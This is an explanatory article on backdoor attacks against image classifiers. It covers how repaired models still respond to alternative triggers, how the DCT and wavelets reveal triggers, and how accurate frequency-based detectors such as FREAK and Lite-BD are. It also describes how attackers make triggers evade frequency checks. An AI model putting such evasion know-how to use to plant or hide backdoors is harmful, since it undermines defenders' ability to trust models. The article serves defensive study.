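Abad and colleagues next repaired CIFAR-10 models with two published methods. BAN retrains the model while disturbing its neurons, and NAD retrains it to imitate the attention maps of a clean network. The attack success rates after repair were:

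| Original trigger | Original, after BAN | Alternative, after BAN | Original, after NAD | Alternative, after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
| Blended picture | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| Warp | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
| Input-aware | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

With ten classes, a rate of about 10% is no better than chance, so nearly all of these models would seem repaired if tested with the original trigger. The researchers also retrained models on correctly labeled images containing the original trigger, a repair called unlearning. Again, the original trigger mostly stopped working, except in the input-aware models, while alternative triggers often remained highly effective. Unlearning the alternative triggers themselves was even less effective. In the CIFAR-10 model with the patch, those triggers still succeeded on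 97.70% of images afterwards.

It's less clear that these alternative triggers use the backdoor, because adversarial examples also work on models with no backdoor. Abad and colleagues tested the attacker's original triggers on clean models and got success rates close to chance, but a more relevant comparison is how often newly optimised changes would succeed on those models. An optimiser that ignored the backdoor direction also reached 99.89% on the CIFAR-10 patch model. On the TinyImageNet patch model, it reached 93.20%, compared with 89.48% for the guided version.

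The paper's main evidence for a connection is an experiment that shifted the internal features of 100 clean images along the backdoor direction. The average probability of the target label rose from about 7% to nearly 100%. Moving along this direction therefore leads to the target label, but ordinary features of that class might point partly the same way. If so, the optimiser could be adding traces of a normal "aeroplane" or "dog" and making little use of the backdoor.

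Each alternative trigger was also made for one image, and Abad and colleagues leave the search for a universal one to future work. An attacker would have to compute a new pattern for every picture, which is much harder than putting a sticker on a road sign. The two face-recognition models from *Neural Cleanse* are stronger evidence for defenders who worry about reusable triggers, because a single new pattern worked on almost every image in those models.

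Finding one pattern is still enough to flag the model as suspicious, and several working patterns give a search more chances to find one. Covering a located sticker also stops an attacker who uses that sticker. But if a defender makes the model unlearn a recovered pattern and then tests the model with the same pattern, a low success rate doesn't show that the backdoor is gone. A better test would search the repaired model from scratch and compare the result with that from a clean model of the same kind.

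*TrojanZoo* includes adversarial retraining, a broader repair that trains a model to resist small changes in general instead of one recovered trigger. This retraining lowered the success rate of the original triggers to about 10% or less for all eight attacks, but also reduced clean accuracy by 10 to 12 points.

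## What does the discrete cosine transform show about a trigger?

Unlike NeuronInspect and *Neural Cleanse*, which both require a model, the discrete cosine transform (DCT) requires only an image. It rewrites the pixels as a weighted sum of cosine patterns. The weights, called coefficients, show how strongly each pattern is present.

### From pixels to coefficients

For a row of N pixels, x₀ to x_{N−1}, the transform is

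X_k = c_k · Σₙ xₙ · cos[(π/N)(n + ½)k], where c₀ = √(1/N) and c_k = √(2/N) for k > 0

Both n and k run from 0 to N − 1, so N pixels give N coefficients. Coefficient 0 measures the overall brightness. Pattern k completes k/2 waves across the row, so pattern 1 goes from bright to dark once, while the last pattern switches between bright and dark at every pixel.

This is the type-II DCT, one of eight versions and the one people usually mean by "the DCT". JPEG compression uses it. With the weights above, the transform is orthonormal, which means the squares of the coefficients add up to the same total as the squares of the pixels. The square of a coefficient is its energy, so we can measure what share of an image's energy lies at each frequency. Published formulas differ in scale. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* gives weights half as large. The documentation of SciPy, a Python library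 for scientific computing, uses those smaller weights with an extra factor of 2 before the sum. Without that factor, an image's coefficients are a quarter of their proper size, but the shape of the spectrum is the same.

For a square image, the transform applies the same operation along the rows and then along the columns:

D_{u,v} = c_u · c_v · Σᵢ Σⱼ x_{i,j} · cos[(π/N)(i + ½)u] · cos[(π/N)(j + ½)v]

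The indices i and u refer to the horizontal direction, and j and v to the vertical. A 32×32 image has 1,024 pixels and 1,024 coefficients in each colour channel.

### A worked example with eight pixels

Take a row of eight pixels, all with a brightness of 100. Its coefficient 0 is 100·√8, or about 282.8, and the other seven are zero. Now raise the fourth pixel to 180. The transform of the new row is the old one plus the transform of the bump:

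| Coefficient | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat row | 282.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Added by the bump | 28.3 | 7.8 | −37.0 | −22.2 | 28.3 | 33.3 | −15.3 | −39.2 |
| Share of the bump's energy | 12.5% | 1.0% | 21.3% | 7.7% | 12.5% | 17.3% | 3.7% | 24.0% |

About 57% of the bump's energy falls in coefficients 4 to 7. This is only 3.6% of the whole row's energy, most of which is plain brightness, but the bump is easy to find because those four coefficients were zero in the flat row.

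The share depends on how sharp the bump is. If we spread the same 80 units of brightness over three pixels, as 20, 40 and 20 with the peak still on the fourth pixel, only 13% of the energy lands in coefficients 4 to 7. Attackers exploit this by using smooth triggers, which put less of their energy in the high frequencies.

The share also depends on the pixel's position, and is 25% if the first pixel is raised instead of the fourth. The DCT treats a row as if its mirror image continued beyond each end, so a raised end pixel behaves like a bump two pixels wide. Triggers often sit in a corner, as in *BadNets*, and the transform makes them look somewhat smoother there.

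### Reading the spectrum of a photograph

Researchers usually plot the absolute values of an image's coefficients as a heatmap. The top left corner holds the low frequencies and the bottom right corner the high ones. The top right corner corresponds to fine vertical stripes and the bottom left to fine horizontal ones. The values drop so quickly away from the top left that the heatmap normally needs a logarithmic scale.

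This drop reflects the fact that, in natural scenes, the light at one point is likely to resemble the light at another (*Spatial regularities*, an online chapter on image statistics). *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2020) explains that the transform can approximate an area of similar colour with a few slowly varying patterns, but needs rapidly varying ones for a sudden change such as an edge, and that most of a photograph changes gradually.

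Classic studies found that the average power of natural images falls roughly as 1/f^α, where f is the frequency and α is about 2. When the frequency is ten times higher, the power is about a hundredth as large. α varies with the subject and is larger for photographs of faces than for natural scenes, so a defender needs a baseline from the same kind of picture.

The heatmaps in this research are also usually averages. Frank and colleagues averaged 10,000 images for each one, which smooths out the differences between pictures. A trace that is obvious in the average can be hard to see in a single suspect image, where a fence or a patch of grass also produces high-frequency energy.

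### What a patch adds to the spectrum

The DCT is linear, so the transform of a sum is the sum of the transforms. The formula for a triggered image, x' = (1 − M)·x + M·Δ, can be rearranged as

x' = x + M·(Δ − x)

and therefore

DCT(x') = DCT(x) + DCT(M·(Δ − x))

The spectrum of a patched image is the original image's spectrum plus the spectrum of the change the patch makes. This change depends on what the patch covers. If a white square covers white sky, the change Δ − x is zero and the spectrum stays the same. A patch can also lower the energy at some frequencies, because coefficients can be positive or negative, and adding 20 to a coefficient of −20 leaves zero.

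If a white 3×3 square covers nine pixels with a brightness of 100 in the bottom right corner of a 32×32 image, it raises each of them by 155 and leaves the rest unchanged. This change alters all 1,024 coefficients. Even though the patch is small and sharp, only about 12% of the change's energy is at high frequencies, meaning coefficients with a horizontal or vertical index of 16 or more. The patch still stands out there because a typical photograph has so little energy at those frequencies.

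Someone who has the same images with and without the trigger can directly measure how it changes their spectrum. *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) divides the DCT spectrum into bands and computes the mean squared difference between clean images and copies with a block of trigger pixels. The seventh band differed most, so the paper treats it as the most sensitive to the trigger and adds high-frequency noise to produce stand-ins for triggered images. But the comparison only shows where the trigger added energy, and the model might rely on other frequencies.

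### Four causes of high-frequency traces

In 2021, Zeng, Park and colleagues examined eight kinds of trigger in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*. They averaged the spectra of 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and 1,000 face photographs with and without the triggers. Every set with triggers had stronger high-frequency components than the clean images, and the same effect appeared in two sets of road-sign images. They built a detector that looks for these high-frequency components, which they attributed to four causes.

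Sharp patches, such as a white square, a small picture pasted into the photograph or a handful of altered pixels, introduce abrupt changes like the bump in the row of eight pixels.

**Blending of unrelated images.** One trigger was a picture of Hello Kitty laid faintly over the whole photograph. Zeng and colleagues attribute its trace to the combination of two unrelated images, which can make neighbouring pixels differ more. There is some reason to doubt this, because the transform is linear. With M = 0.2 everywhere, each coefficient of the result is 0.8 times the photograph's plus 0.2 times the pattern's. If the pattern were another photograph with a similar spectrum, the energy at each frequency (leaving aside overall brightness) would average 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 times the original, so blending would weaken the high frequencies along with the rest. The trace more likely comes from the cartoon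 itself, whose sharp outlines give it more high-frequency energy than a photograph has. If so, a faint overlay of a blurred photograph would probably not leave the same trace.

Zeng and colleagues' explanation is more convincing for a watermark stamped at full strength, because the watermark's strokes are unrelated to the surrounding pixels and create new edges.

**Noise-like perturbations.** Some attackers compute a faint pattern with a limit on its total size, and it often looks like noise. If the noise at each pixel is independent, an orthonormal transform spreads its energy evenly over all coefficients. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 adds an average of 25 to the energy of each coefficient. This is negligible for the brightness coefficient, which has an energy of about 15 million in a 32×32 image with an average brightness of 120. But 768 of the 1,024 coefficients have at least one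 index of 16 or more, so three quarters of the noise energy falls in the part of the spectrum where photographs have the least energy.

An attacker can also use a generative network to add a trigger such as a smile to a face. A generator starts from a small set of numbers and enlarges it in steps, which is called upsampling. One of the networks Frank and colleagues studied goes from 100 numbers to an image of 1,024×1,024 pixels. Each step has to fill in missing pixels. If a step doubles a row of four pixels that all have the value 100 by inserting zeros, the result is 100, 0, 100, 0, 100, 0, 100, 0, and about 41% of its energy lies in coefficient 7. Later layers can smooth the gaps, but may not remove them completely.

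Frank and colleagues tested this explanation by training three versions of StyleGAN, a generator of realistic images, on photographs of bedrooms. One version copied the nearest pixel, and the other two also smoothed the result with the filters [1, 2, 1] and [1, 4, 6, 4, 1]. The artefacts in the average spectrum became weaker as the filter became wider. They also found grid-like patterns in the spectra of several other generators trained on photographs of dogs. Some of these generators used enlargement methods adopted to remove visible grids from the pixels, but traces remained in the frequencies.

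### Newer generators leave different traces

Zeng and colleagues called the high-frequency traces of generators inevitable, but their evidence came from generative adversarial networks. Diffusion models, which turn noise into an image in many steps, have since become dominant. *S^2F-Net* (2026) reports that newer generators have largely suppressed the older traces and that the average DCT heatmaps of diffusion images lack the usual clusters at high frequencies. According to *Enhancing Frequency Forgery Clues for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2025), diffusion images still differ most from real ones at high frequencies, but they tend to be smoother and lack fine detail. A defender who checks only for excess high-frequency content would miss this difference.

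*Beyond Spectral Peaks* (2025), however, reports strong peaks in the spectra of images from every generator it examined, typically at periods of 4, 8 or 16 pixels. It looked at noise residuals, which remain after most of the picture's content is removed. This may explain why the peaks are visible there but not in the ordinary DCT heatmaps of *S^2F-Net*. The usual explanation for the peaks is again upsampling, although the training data may also contribute.

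Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection*, looked for a trace that different types of generator share. They used the Fourier transform, a close relative of the DCT, and averaged the power over all directions to get one curve per image set. Some generators had too much energy at high frequencies and some too little. In real photographs, the curve kept falling up to the highest frequency, while in generated images it turned upwards near the end. They measure the upturn as

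uplift = log₁₀ S(1) − min log₁₀ S(ρ)

where S is the power, ρ is the frequency as a fraction of the highest one, and the minimum covers only the upper end of the curve. An uplift of 0.3 means that the power at the very end is about twice that at the lowest point.

They trace the upturn to the nonlinear operations between a generator's layers. A linear filter can only strengthen or weaken frequencies already present, but a nonlinear operation creates new ones. For example, squaring a wave with three cycles gives a wave with six cycles plus a constant. The upturn almost disappeared when they removed the nonlinear operations from an image generator's decoder. It also weakened greatly when they replaced the trained weights with random ones, so upsampling is not the only cause.

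None of these four studies tested backdoor triggers. But they suggest that a trigger made with a current generator would probably still leave a trace, though not necessarily the broad high-frequency excess that Zeng and colleagues saw in 2021.

### Which pattern, but not where

Each coefficient of a whole-image DCT measures the strength of one pattern across all the pixels, so it doesn't show where the trigger is.

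A heatmap of coefficient sizes can even be identical for triggers in different places. In *Twin Trigger Generative Networks for Backdoor Attacks against Object Detection*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) work this out for white squares in the corners. Moving a square to the mirrored position changes the sign of every coefficient with an odd index in that direction and leaves the others alone:

cos[(π/N)(N − 1 − n + ½)k] = (−1)^k · cos[(π/N)(n + ½)k]

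On a plain background, a square in the top left corner gives the same heatmap as one in the bottom left, because the heatmap omits the coefficients' signs. The complete set of coefficients still contains the position, since the inverse transform recovers every pixel. But the position depends on the signs and sizes of many coefficients together, so omitting the signs removes much of that information.

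We can also calculate how widely a compact trigger must spread in frequency. In a 32×32 image, no cosine pattern has a value above 2/32 at any pixel, so a change confined to m pixels can put at most m/256 of its energy into any one coefficient. For nine pixels the limit is 3.5%, and the largest coefficient of the white corner square holds 3.3%. Likewise, a trigger made of m coefficients can put at most m/256 of its energy into any one pixel.

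In the extreme case, the attacker alters a single coefficient, which changes every pixel. Even if the attacker raises it by 50, no pixel changes by more than about 3 on the scale from 0 to 255. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain* (2022) notes that such small changes are hard for people to notice. The change isn't confined to a region that a defender could cover, but the defender may be able to remove the altered frequency.

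*Checkerboard* (2026) tests this kind of removal on its own trigger, a pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next. In a 32×32 image, such a pattern has about 66% of its energy in the single bottom-right coefficient of the spectrum. Setting the bottom-right 16×16 coefficients to zero would remove about 96% of the energy. In the experiments, removing high-frequency coefficients suppressed the trigger but was much less effective against a coarser checkerboard. Finding a trigger's frequencies can therefore help with purification even when the trigger is spread across the whole image.

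An image generator can also leave traces outside the region the attacker meant to change. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) found that standard inpainting, in which a generator repaints part of an image, leaves grid-like traces in the spectrum of the whole image. A modified procedure removed these traces and reduced the spectral difference from real images by a factor of 12 on photographs of indoor scenes, but by only about 16% on faces. A defender who finds such a trace can't assume that it marks the edited region. Defences such as Februus and TRIM also repaint suspicious regions with a generator, which might leave traces of its own, so it would be safer to compute the spectrum before the repainting.

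### Recovering position with blocks and wavelets

A defender can partly locate the trigger by transforming small blocks of the image separately. JPEG uses blocks of 8×8 pixels, so a 32×32 image has 16 of them. The white 3×3 square in the corner lies inside one block and changes only that block's 64 coefficients. If the defender marks the whole block, the IoU is 9/64, or 0.14. If the square straddles the point where four blocks meet and the defender marks all four, the IoU falls to 0.04, much as it does with a coarse Grad-CAM map.

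Dividing the image into blocks gives a coarser view of frequency. Neighbouring patterns differ by half a wave per 8 pixels in an 8-pixel block and by half a wave per 32 pixels in the whole image, so each step in frequency is four times as large in the block. A trigger that occupies one coefficient of the whole-image DCT will usually spread over several coefficients in every block. Even smaller blocks show position more precisely but frequency less precisely, and a one-pixel block contains only that pixel's brightness.

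Dividing the image into blocks doesn't help locate a trigger if the attacker changes every block. In *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, Wang and colleagues change one middle frequency and one high frequency in each block. A map of the blocks would then show much the same disturbance everywhere, so it would reveal the frequencies but not a region.

Wavelets use a different compromise. Their patterns are short waves, narrow for fine detail and wide for coarse structure, so they give precise positions for high frequencies and precise frequencies for low ones. The simplest kind, the Haar wavelet, compares neighbouring pixels in pairs and then repeats the comparison on the pair sums. In the row of eight pixels with the raised fourth pixel, the finest level has four coefficients:

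(100 − 100)/√2 = 0, (100 − 180)/√2 = −56.6, 0 and 0

Only one of these four wavelet coefficients is nonzero, and it belongs to the third and fourth pixels, so it locates the bump to within two pixels. It also holds half of the bump's energy, while the largest DCT coefficient holds 24%. But the four wavelet coefficients together cover roughly the upper half of the frequency range, which the DCT divides into four steps. A defender who uses them couldn't tell a disturbance at DCT coefficient 5 from one at coefficient 7.

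Li and Zhang's group built a detector in 2026 that combines the local and whole-image views. During training, it learns from DCT statistics of small areas as well as the averaged spectrum, because averaging can hide local differences. When searching for a trigger, though, the block with the most energy needs the same covering or paste test as a hot region in a saliency map, because lettering, foliage and the edge of a road sign also produce strong high-frequency coefficients in their own blocks.

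## How well do frequency methods pick out triggered images?

Clean images also contain some high-frequency energy, so a detector has to learn how much is normal. In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021), Zeng and colleagues trained a classifier to label an image as clean or triggered based on its DCT.

### Training a detector without real triggers

A defender rarely knows what the attacker's trigger looks like, so Zeng and colleagues trained their detector on substitute triggers. They altered clean images with white rectangles, coloured rectangles, Gaussian noise, shadows or a faint overlay of another picture from the same data set, and chose the sizes, shapes and positions at random. They then trained the detector to distinguish the DCTs of these altered images from those of clean ones, which required neither the real triggers nor the model under attack. For CIFAR-10, the training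 set had 50,000 clean and 50,000 altered images.

Zeng and colleagues then tested the detector on real triggers: seven on CIFAR-10, the same seven on German road signs, and six on photographs of faces. The average detection rate over these 20 combinations was 98.5%, and the lowest was 90.50%, for a white square on CIFAR-10. As a control, they also trained detectors on the pixels instead of the DCT. The average of the published rates for these detectors is 45.7%, and they detected 1.38% of the CIFAR-10 images with the white square.

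The DCT contains the same information as the pixels, so its only possible advantage is that a classifier can learn the trace from it more easily. For the face photographs, the detector on the DCT was a linear model, which multiplies each coefficient by a weight and adds up the results. Any such model could be rewritten as a linear model on the pixels with the same output. If the control was also linear, its poor results on faces must come from how the training went, or from a nonlinear step such as taking the coefficients' absolute values.

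On the small images of CIFAR-10, a linear model detected only 28.41% of images with the white square, and a network with five convolutional layers detected 77.33%. Zeng and colleagues settled on six layers because that was the first network to do well on every trigger they tested. The real triggers therefore influenced the detector's design, even though they weren't in its training set. A defender without those triggers would have had little reason to add the sixth layer, which raised accuracy on the training set only from 98.58% to 98.64%.

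### The false alarms behind the 98.5%

A detector that flagged every image would have a detection rate of 100%, so the rate means little without the share of clean images that the detector flags. The published tables give accuracy instead, but half of each test set was clean, which is enough to work out the missing figure. Accuracy is then the average of the detection rate and the share of clean images that pass:

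share of clean images passed = 2 × accuracy − detection rate

For the white square on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 94.10%, so 2 × 94.10 − 90.50 = 97.70% of clean images passed and the detector flagged the other 2.3%. The other six triggers give the same figure, as they should if the clean images were the same each time. The results for all three data sets are:

| Data | Triggered images detected, DCT | Clean images flagged, DCT | Triggered images detected, pixels | Clean images flagged, pixels |
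|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 98.0% | 2.3% | 26.3% | 1.9% |
| German road signs | 98.1% | 12.1% | 36.4% | 6–20% |
| Faces | 99.5% | 1.4% | 79.1% | 66–68% |

The pixel detector flagged 79.1% of triggered faces, but also about two thirds of the clean photographs. The DCT detector's 1.4% false-positive rate on faces excludes one trigger, a smile added by a generative network, for which the same calculation gives 12.1%. Either that test used different clean images or the published accuracy is wrong. The results for that trigger, 93.96% accuracy and 100% detection, also appear together twice in the road-sign results.

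The detector wrongly flagged about one in eight clean road-sign images as triggered, even though it was trained on images from the same data set. The sharp borders and lettering on road signs may make these images harder to distinguish from ones with a pasted rectangle.

### Moving the detector to other pictures

A defender may not have thousands of clean images of the right kind. Zeng and colleagues therefore tried detectors on data sets other than the ones used to train them, including a collection of Chinese road signs. They also fine-tuned each detector, which means continuing its training briefly, on 100 clean images from the new data set and 100 altered ones. The same formula gives the false positive rates:

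| Detector trained on | Tested on | Clean images flagged | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | German road signs | 63% | 17% |
| CIFAR-10 | Chinese road signs | 76% | 25% |
| German road signs | Chinese road signs | 71% | 33% |
| Both | Chinese road signs | 61% | 29% |

Without fine-tuning, the CIFAR-10 detector flagged most pictures of German road signs, triggered or clean. This is the main reason it caught between 96.18% and 99.99% of the triggered ones, more than the purpose-built detector for some triggers. The normal spectrum depends on the subject, as the previous section showed, so a detector that has learned the spectrum of animals and vehicles will probably flag a road sign's ordinary spectrum as tampering.

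Fine-tuning removed most of the false alarms on German road signs, but the false alarm rate of 17% was still higher than the 12.1% of the detector trained on those signs from the start. Fine-tuning also lowered the detection rate for blended triggers from 96.18% to 45.67%. Zeng and colleagues attribute this drop to the large difference between CIFAR-10 and the road signs. The small sample may have contributed, because 100 altered images divided evenly among five kinds of alteration would include only 20 blends. On the Chinese signs, fine-tuned detectors still caught between 92% and 99% of blended triggers.

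Zeng and colleagues recommend training on large public data sets and then fine-tuning, and report that combining CIFAR-10 with German road signs improved results on the Chinese signs. The detector trained on both had fewer false positives before fine-tuning, but afterwards the detector trained on CIFAR-10 alone had the lowest false positive rate, although its initial training included no road signs.

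### What happens when triggers are rare

Half of the images in these tests were triggered, which is very unlikely in normal use. Precision, the share of flagged images that are really triggered, depends on how common triggers are:

precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

Here p is the share of incoming images that carry a trigger, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate. If 20 of 10,000 images are triggered, as in the earlier example, p is 0.2%. The CIFAR-10 detector would catch nearly all 20 but also flag about 230 clean images, so its precision would be 8%. The road-sign detector would raise about 1,200 false alarms, for a precision of 1.6%. The CIFAR-10 detector would raise about 6,300 false alarms if used on road signs without fine-tuning, and only one flagged image in 300 would be triggered.

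At this prevalence, half of a detector's alarms would be correct only if it flagged no more than about 0.2% of clean images. All of the detectors above flag far more than that. They could still be useful as a fast first filter, with a slower method such as a paste test for the flagged images.

The CIFAR-10 detector's precision rises to 83% on a training set in which the attacker has added the trigger to 10% of the images, a common rate in experiments. A false alarm there also does no more than remove one clean image from the training set. But if the attacker has poisoned only a tiny share of the images, as Chen and colleagues did, almost every image removed would be clean.

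### Measuring the model's sensitivity instead

Zeng and colleagues' detector examines how much energy an image has at each frequency, but much of that energy may not affect the model's prediction. A defender with the model's weights can also measure which frequencies do affect it. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, do this by taking the Fourier transform of the input gradient, which a plain saliency map shows pixel by pixel.

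Suppose a row of four pixels has gradients of 1, −1, 1 and −1. A saliency map, which uses absolute values, gives all four pixels the same score. If every pixel brightens by one unit, the effects cancel out and the model's score stays the same. If the pixels alternately brighten and darken by one unit, the score rises by 4. The model is therefore sensitive only to the fastest wave that fits in the row, as the transform of the gradient shows.

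Hammoud, Bibi and colleagues (2023), in *Don't FREAK Out*, built a detector on this connection between saliency and frequency. The Fourier transform F(x) gives each wave in an image a magnitude, which measures its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. Their detector, FREAK, computes

s(x) = ∂f_c(x) / ∂|F(x)|

where f_c is the raw score of the label c that the model returned. This is a saliency map with one value per frequency instead of one per pixel. FREAK then converts the map into a decision:

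1. It marks the 5,000 frequencies with the largest values of s as 1 and the rest as 0. A 224×224 image has 50,176 frequencies in each colour channel.
2. It divides the marked map into cells with a 12×12 filter and counts the marks in each, which gives a coarse picture of where the sensitive frequencies lie.
3. It compares this picture with the average for 32 clean images, using the Wasserstein distance. This distance measures how far the marks would have to move to turn one arrangement into the other.
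4. It computes the same distance for another 128 clean images and fits a bell curve to the results, with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

The score of a new image with distance d is the log-likelihood under that curve:

L(d) = −½·log(2πσ²) − (d − μ)²/(2σ²)

FREAK flags the image if L(d) is more than one standard deviation away from the average score of the 128 clean images. L(d) depends only on how far d is from μ, so if the clean distances follow the bell curve exactly, the rule flags any image whose distance is more than about 1.55σ from the mean. With μ = 20 and σ = 4, images with distances between 13.8 and 26.2 would pass.

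About 12% of clean images would fall outside those limits, but FREAK flagged at most 5.31% of clean images in the main tests (described below), so the real distances there can't follow the curve closely. A few clean images with extreme distances would explain the difference, because they increase the spread of the scores and make the rule more lenient. The 128 images might include only a handful of these, so a different sample could change the limit noticeably.

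### Which triggers FREAK detects

Hammoud and colleagues tested FREAK on ResNet-18 models trained on ImageNet, with 5,000 triggered and 5,000 clean images. The results were:

| Trigger | Triggered images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A middle and a high frequency | 100.00% | 1.39% |
| Frequencies to which a normal model is most sensitive | 99.25% | 1.56% |
| Low frequencies from another picture | 90.15% | 5.31% |
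| Patch | 96.60% | 2.73% |
| Wave pattern over the whole image | 84.51% | 4.74% |
| Blended picture | 9.11% | 3.91% |
| Warp | 2.34% | 1.95% |

The false positive rate differs between rows because each row has its own backdoored model, which FREAK uses to measure clean images. Even at the lowest rate, 1.39%, the earlier example would have about 139 false alarms alongside its 20 triggered images.

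FREAK flagged warped images hardly more often than clean ones. A warp moves existing edges slightly, so the model may still rely on much the same frequencies. The detection rate was lower when the trigger was low-frequency content from another picture, which Hammoud and colleagues similarly attribute to clean networks already using low frequencies. They leave the failures on warped and blended images largely unexplained and call for tests on more triggers built in pixel space.

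The two detectors measure different things, as can be seen from their results on blended images. Zeng and colleagues' detector caught 96.30% of them on CIFAR-10, while FREAK caught 9.11% on ImageNet. The data sets differ, so the rates aren't exactly comparable, but a blended cartoon could easily add high-frequency energy to an image without changing the arrangement of the frequencies that matter most to the model. Abbasi and colleagues warn that a detector tuned to one kind of trigger can fail badly on others. Running both detectors would cover more triggers but would also produce the false alarms of both.

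FREAK comes closer than Zeng and colleagues' detector to locating a trigger, because it marks particular frequencies before it computes the distance. But it marks 5,000 frequencies, so if a trigger occupied two and both were marked, the IoU would be 0.0004. The marks might also miss the trigger entirely because, as with a bright patch, the gradient can be close to zero once the model responds fully to the trigger. FREAK could still flag such an image, because it only requires the arrangement of marks to be unusual. Purification, which Hammoud and colleagues propose as a next step, would depend much more on marking the right frequencies.

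### Fourier heatmaps

A defender who can only query the model can measure its sensitivity by adding waves to images and counting the errors. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, call the result a Fourier heatmap. For each frequency (i, j), they construct a wave pattern U of that frequency alone, scaled so that its squared values add up to 1, and add it to a test image X:

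X' = X + r·v·U_{i,j}

Here v sets the strength, and r is randomly 1 or −1. The heatmap shows the model's error rate on many such images at each frequency, usually with the lowest frequencies in the centre. A hot point at the edge of the map means a rapidly varying wave causes many errors.

The method resembles occlusion, with a wave in place of the grey square, and it can also take a lot of computation. A 32×32 image has 514 distinct waves, so a heatmap based on 1,000 images, the number Yin and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, takes about half a million predictions. Their waves were much stronger than the tiny changes a gradient describes. With v = 4 in each colour channel and brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, the typical change per pixel is 4/32 = 0.125, or about 32 of the usual 255 levels.

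A hot region in a Fourier heatmap is poor evidence of a backdoor. Yin and colleagues found that ordinarily trained models were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, and some Fourier patterns pushed the error rate on ImageNet above 90%. Models trained on noisy images were much less sensitive at high frequencies. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that sensitivity also depends on the data set, the training method and the architecture. A defender comparing a suspect model with a clean one would have to match all three.

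Comparing a suspect model's frequency heatmap with a clean model's could fail to reveal a backdoor. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (Hammoud and Ghanem, 2021) used heatmaps to place the trigger at frequencies where a clean network was already sensitive, so the backdoored and clean models might have similar heatmaps. It would probably help to also record which label the model gives each image after a wave of a single frequency is added. A wave that confuses a normal model could scatter its errors over many labels, while a wave that activates a backdoor should send most images to one. But a backdoor whose trigger requires several frequencies together might not respond to any single wave.

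### Do newer defences locate a band?

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 include frequency-based defences, but most of these defences only flag images. *3S-Attack* (2025) describes one that converts each image into a vector of frequency responses and clusters the vectors. This defence needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the target label. The clusters separate suspicious images from clean ones but do not show which frequencies carry the trigger.

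*Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) trained a linear detector on the logarithms of each image's Fourier magnitudes. It reports balanced accuracy, which averages the share of triggered images flagged and the share of clean images passed, so guessing scores 50%. Even when trained on the same kind of trigger, the detector scored only 58.7% for an image-specific frequency trigger, 71.0% for a fine pattern and 86.9% for a coarse one. At 86.9%, a detector that made both kinds of error equally often would flag 13.1% of clean images. The detector also performed poorly on triggers it had not trained on. These results are much weaker than the 2021 results, but Zeng and colleagues' linear detector also performed poorly on small images, and the 2026 paper notes that a different detector might do better.

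*A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (August 2025) identifies a trigger's frequency band, but only for a trigger that the defender has added. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own data, and a server combines their updates. The server finds the band by comparing clean images with copies that have an added trigger, as described in the previous section, so it can't find the band of an unknown trigger this way.

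The bands are also coarse. Each boundary lies twice as far along the spectrum's diagonal as the one before, so the last band holds about half of the coefficients. The whole defence lowered the attack success rate of a patch on CIFAR-10 from 96.11% to 2.77%. But the server also filters out suspicious updates and retrains the combined model with help from CLIP, a model trained on images and text, so this result doesn't measure how much the band comparison contributed.

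A defender can also remove a band chosen in advance, as in the tests on *Checkerboard*, but this works only if the trigger lies in that band. *Lite-BD* (Miah and Bi, 2026) instead searches for the band, using only the labels that the model returns. It first shrinks the image and enlarges it again with a network trained to restore detail. If the label stays the same, it divides the Fourier spectrum into rings around the lowest frequency and removes one ring at a time. If removing a ring changes the label, Lite-BD treats that ring as the trigger's band. If several rings qualify, it chooses the one with the highest frequencies, since removing it does the least damage to the picture.

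In tests on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 images per trigger, the attack success rates were:

| Trigger | No defence | Resizing only | Ring removal only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100.0% | 4.0% | 98.2% | 1.7% |
| Blended picture | 99.9% | 3.8% | 84.2% | 1.4% |
| Warp | 100.0% | 6.6% | 98.2% | 4.3% |
| Wave pattern | 99.9% | 95.3% | 3.2% | 22.6% |
| Smooth trigger | 99.7% | 94.4% | 21.1% | 11.1% |

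Ring removal works better for wave patterns than for patches, as we would expect. A wave pattern can lie almost entirely within a single ring, while a patch spreads over so many frequencies that most of it survives the loss of any one ring. Resizing the image first made the result worse for the wave pattern, perhaps because the enlarging network redrew the waves and spread them over more frequencies.

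Miah and Bi measure labels rather than localisation, so their results don't show how often the chosen ring matched the trigger's true frequencies. A ring includes waves in every direction, so it can't distinguish vertical stripes from horizontal ones with the same spacing. When several rings change the label, the preference for high frequencies could select a ring containing only a small part of the trigger.

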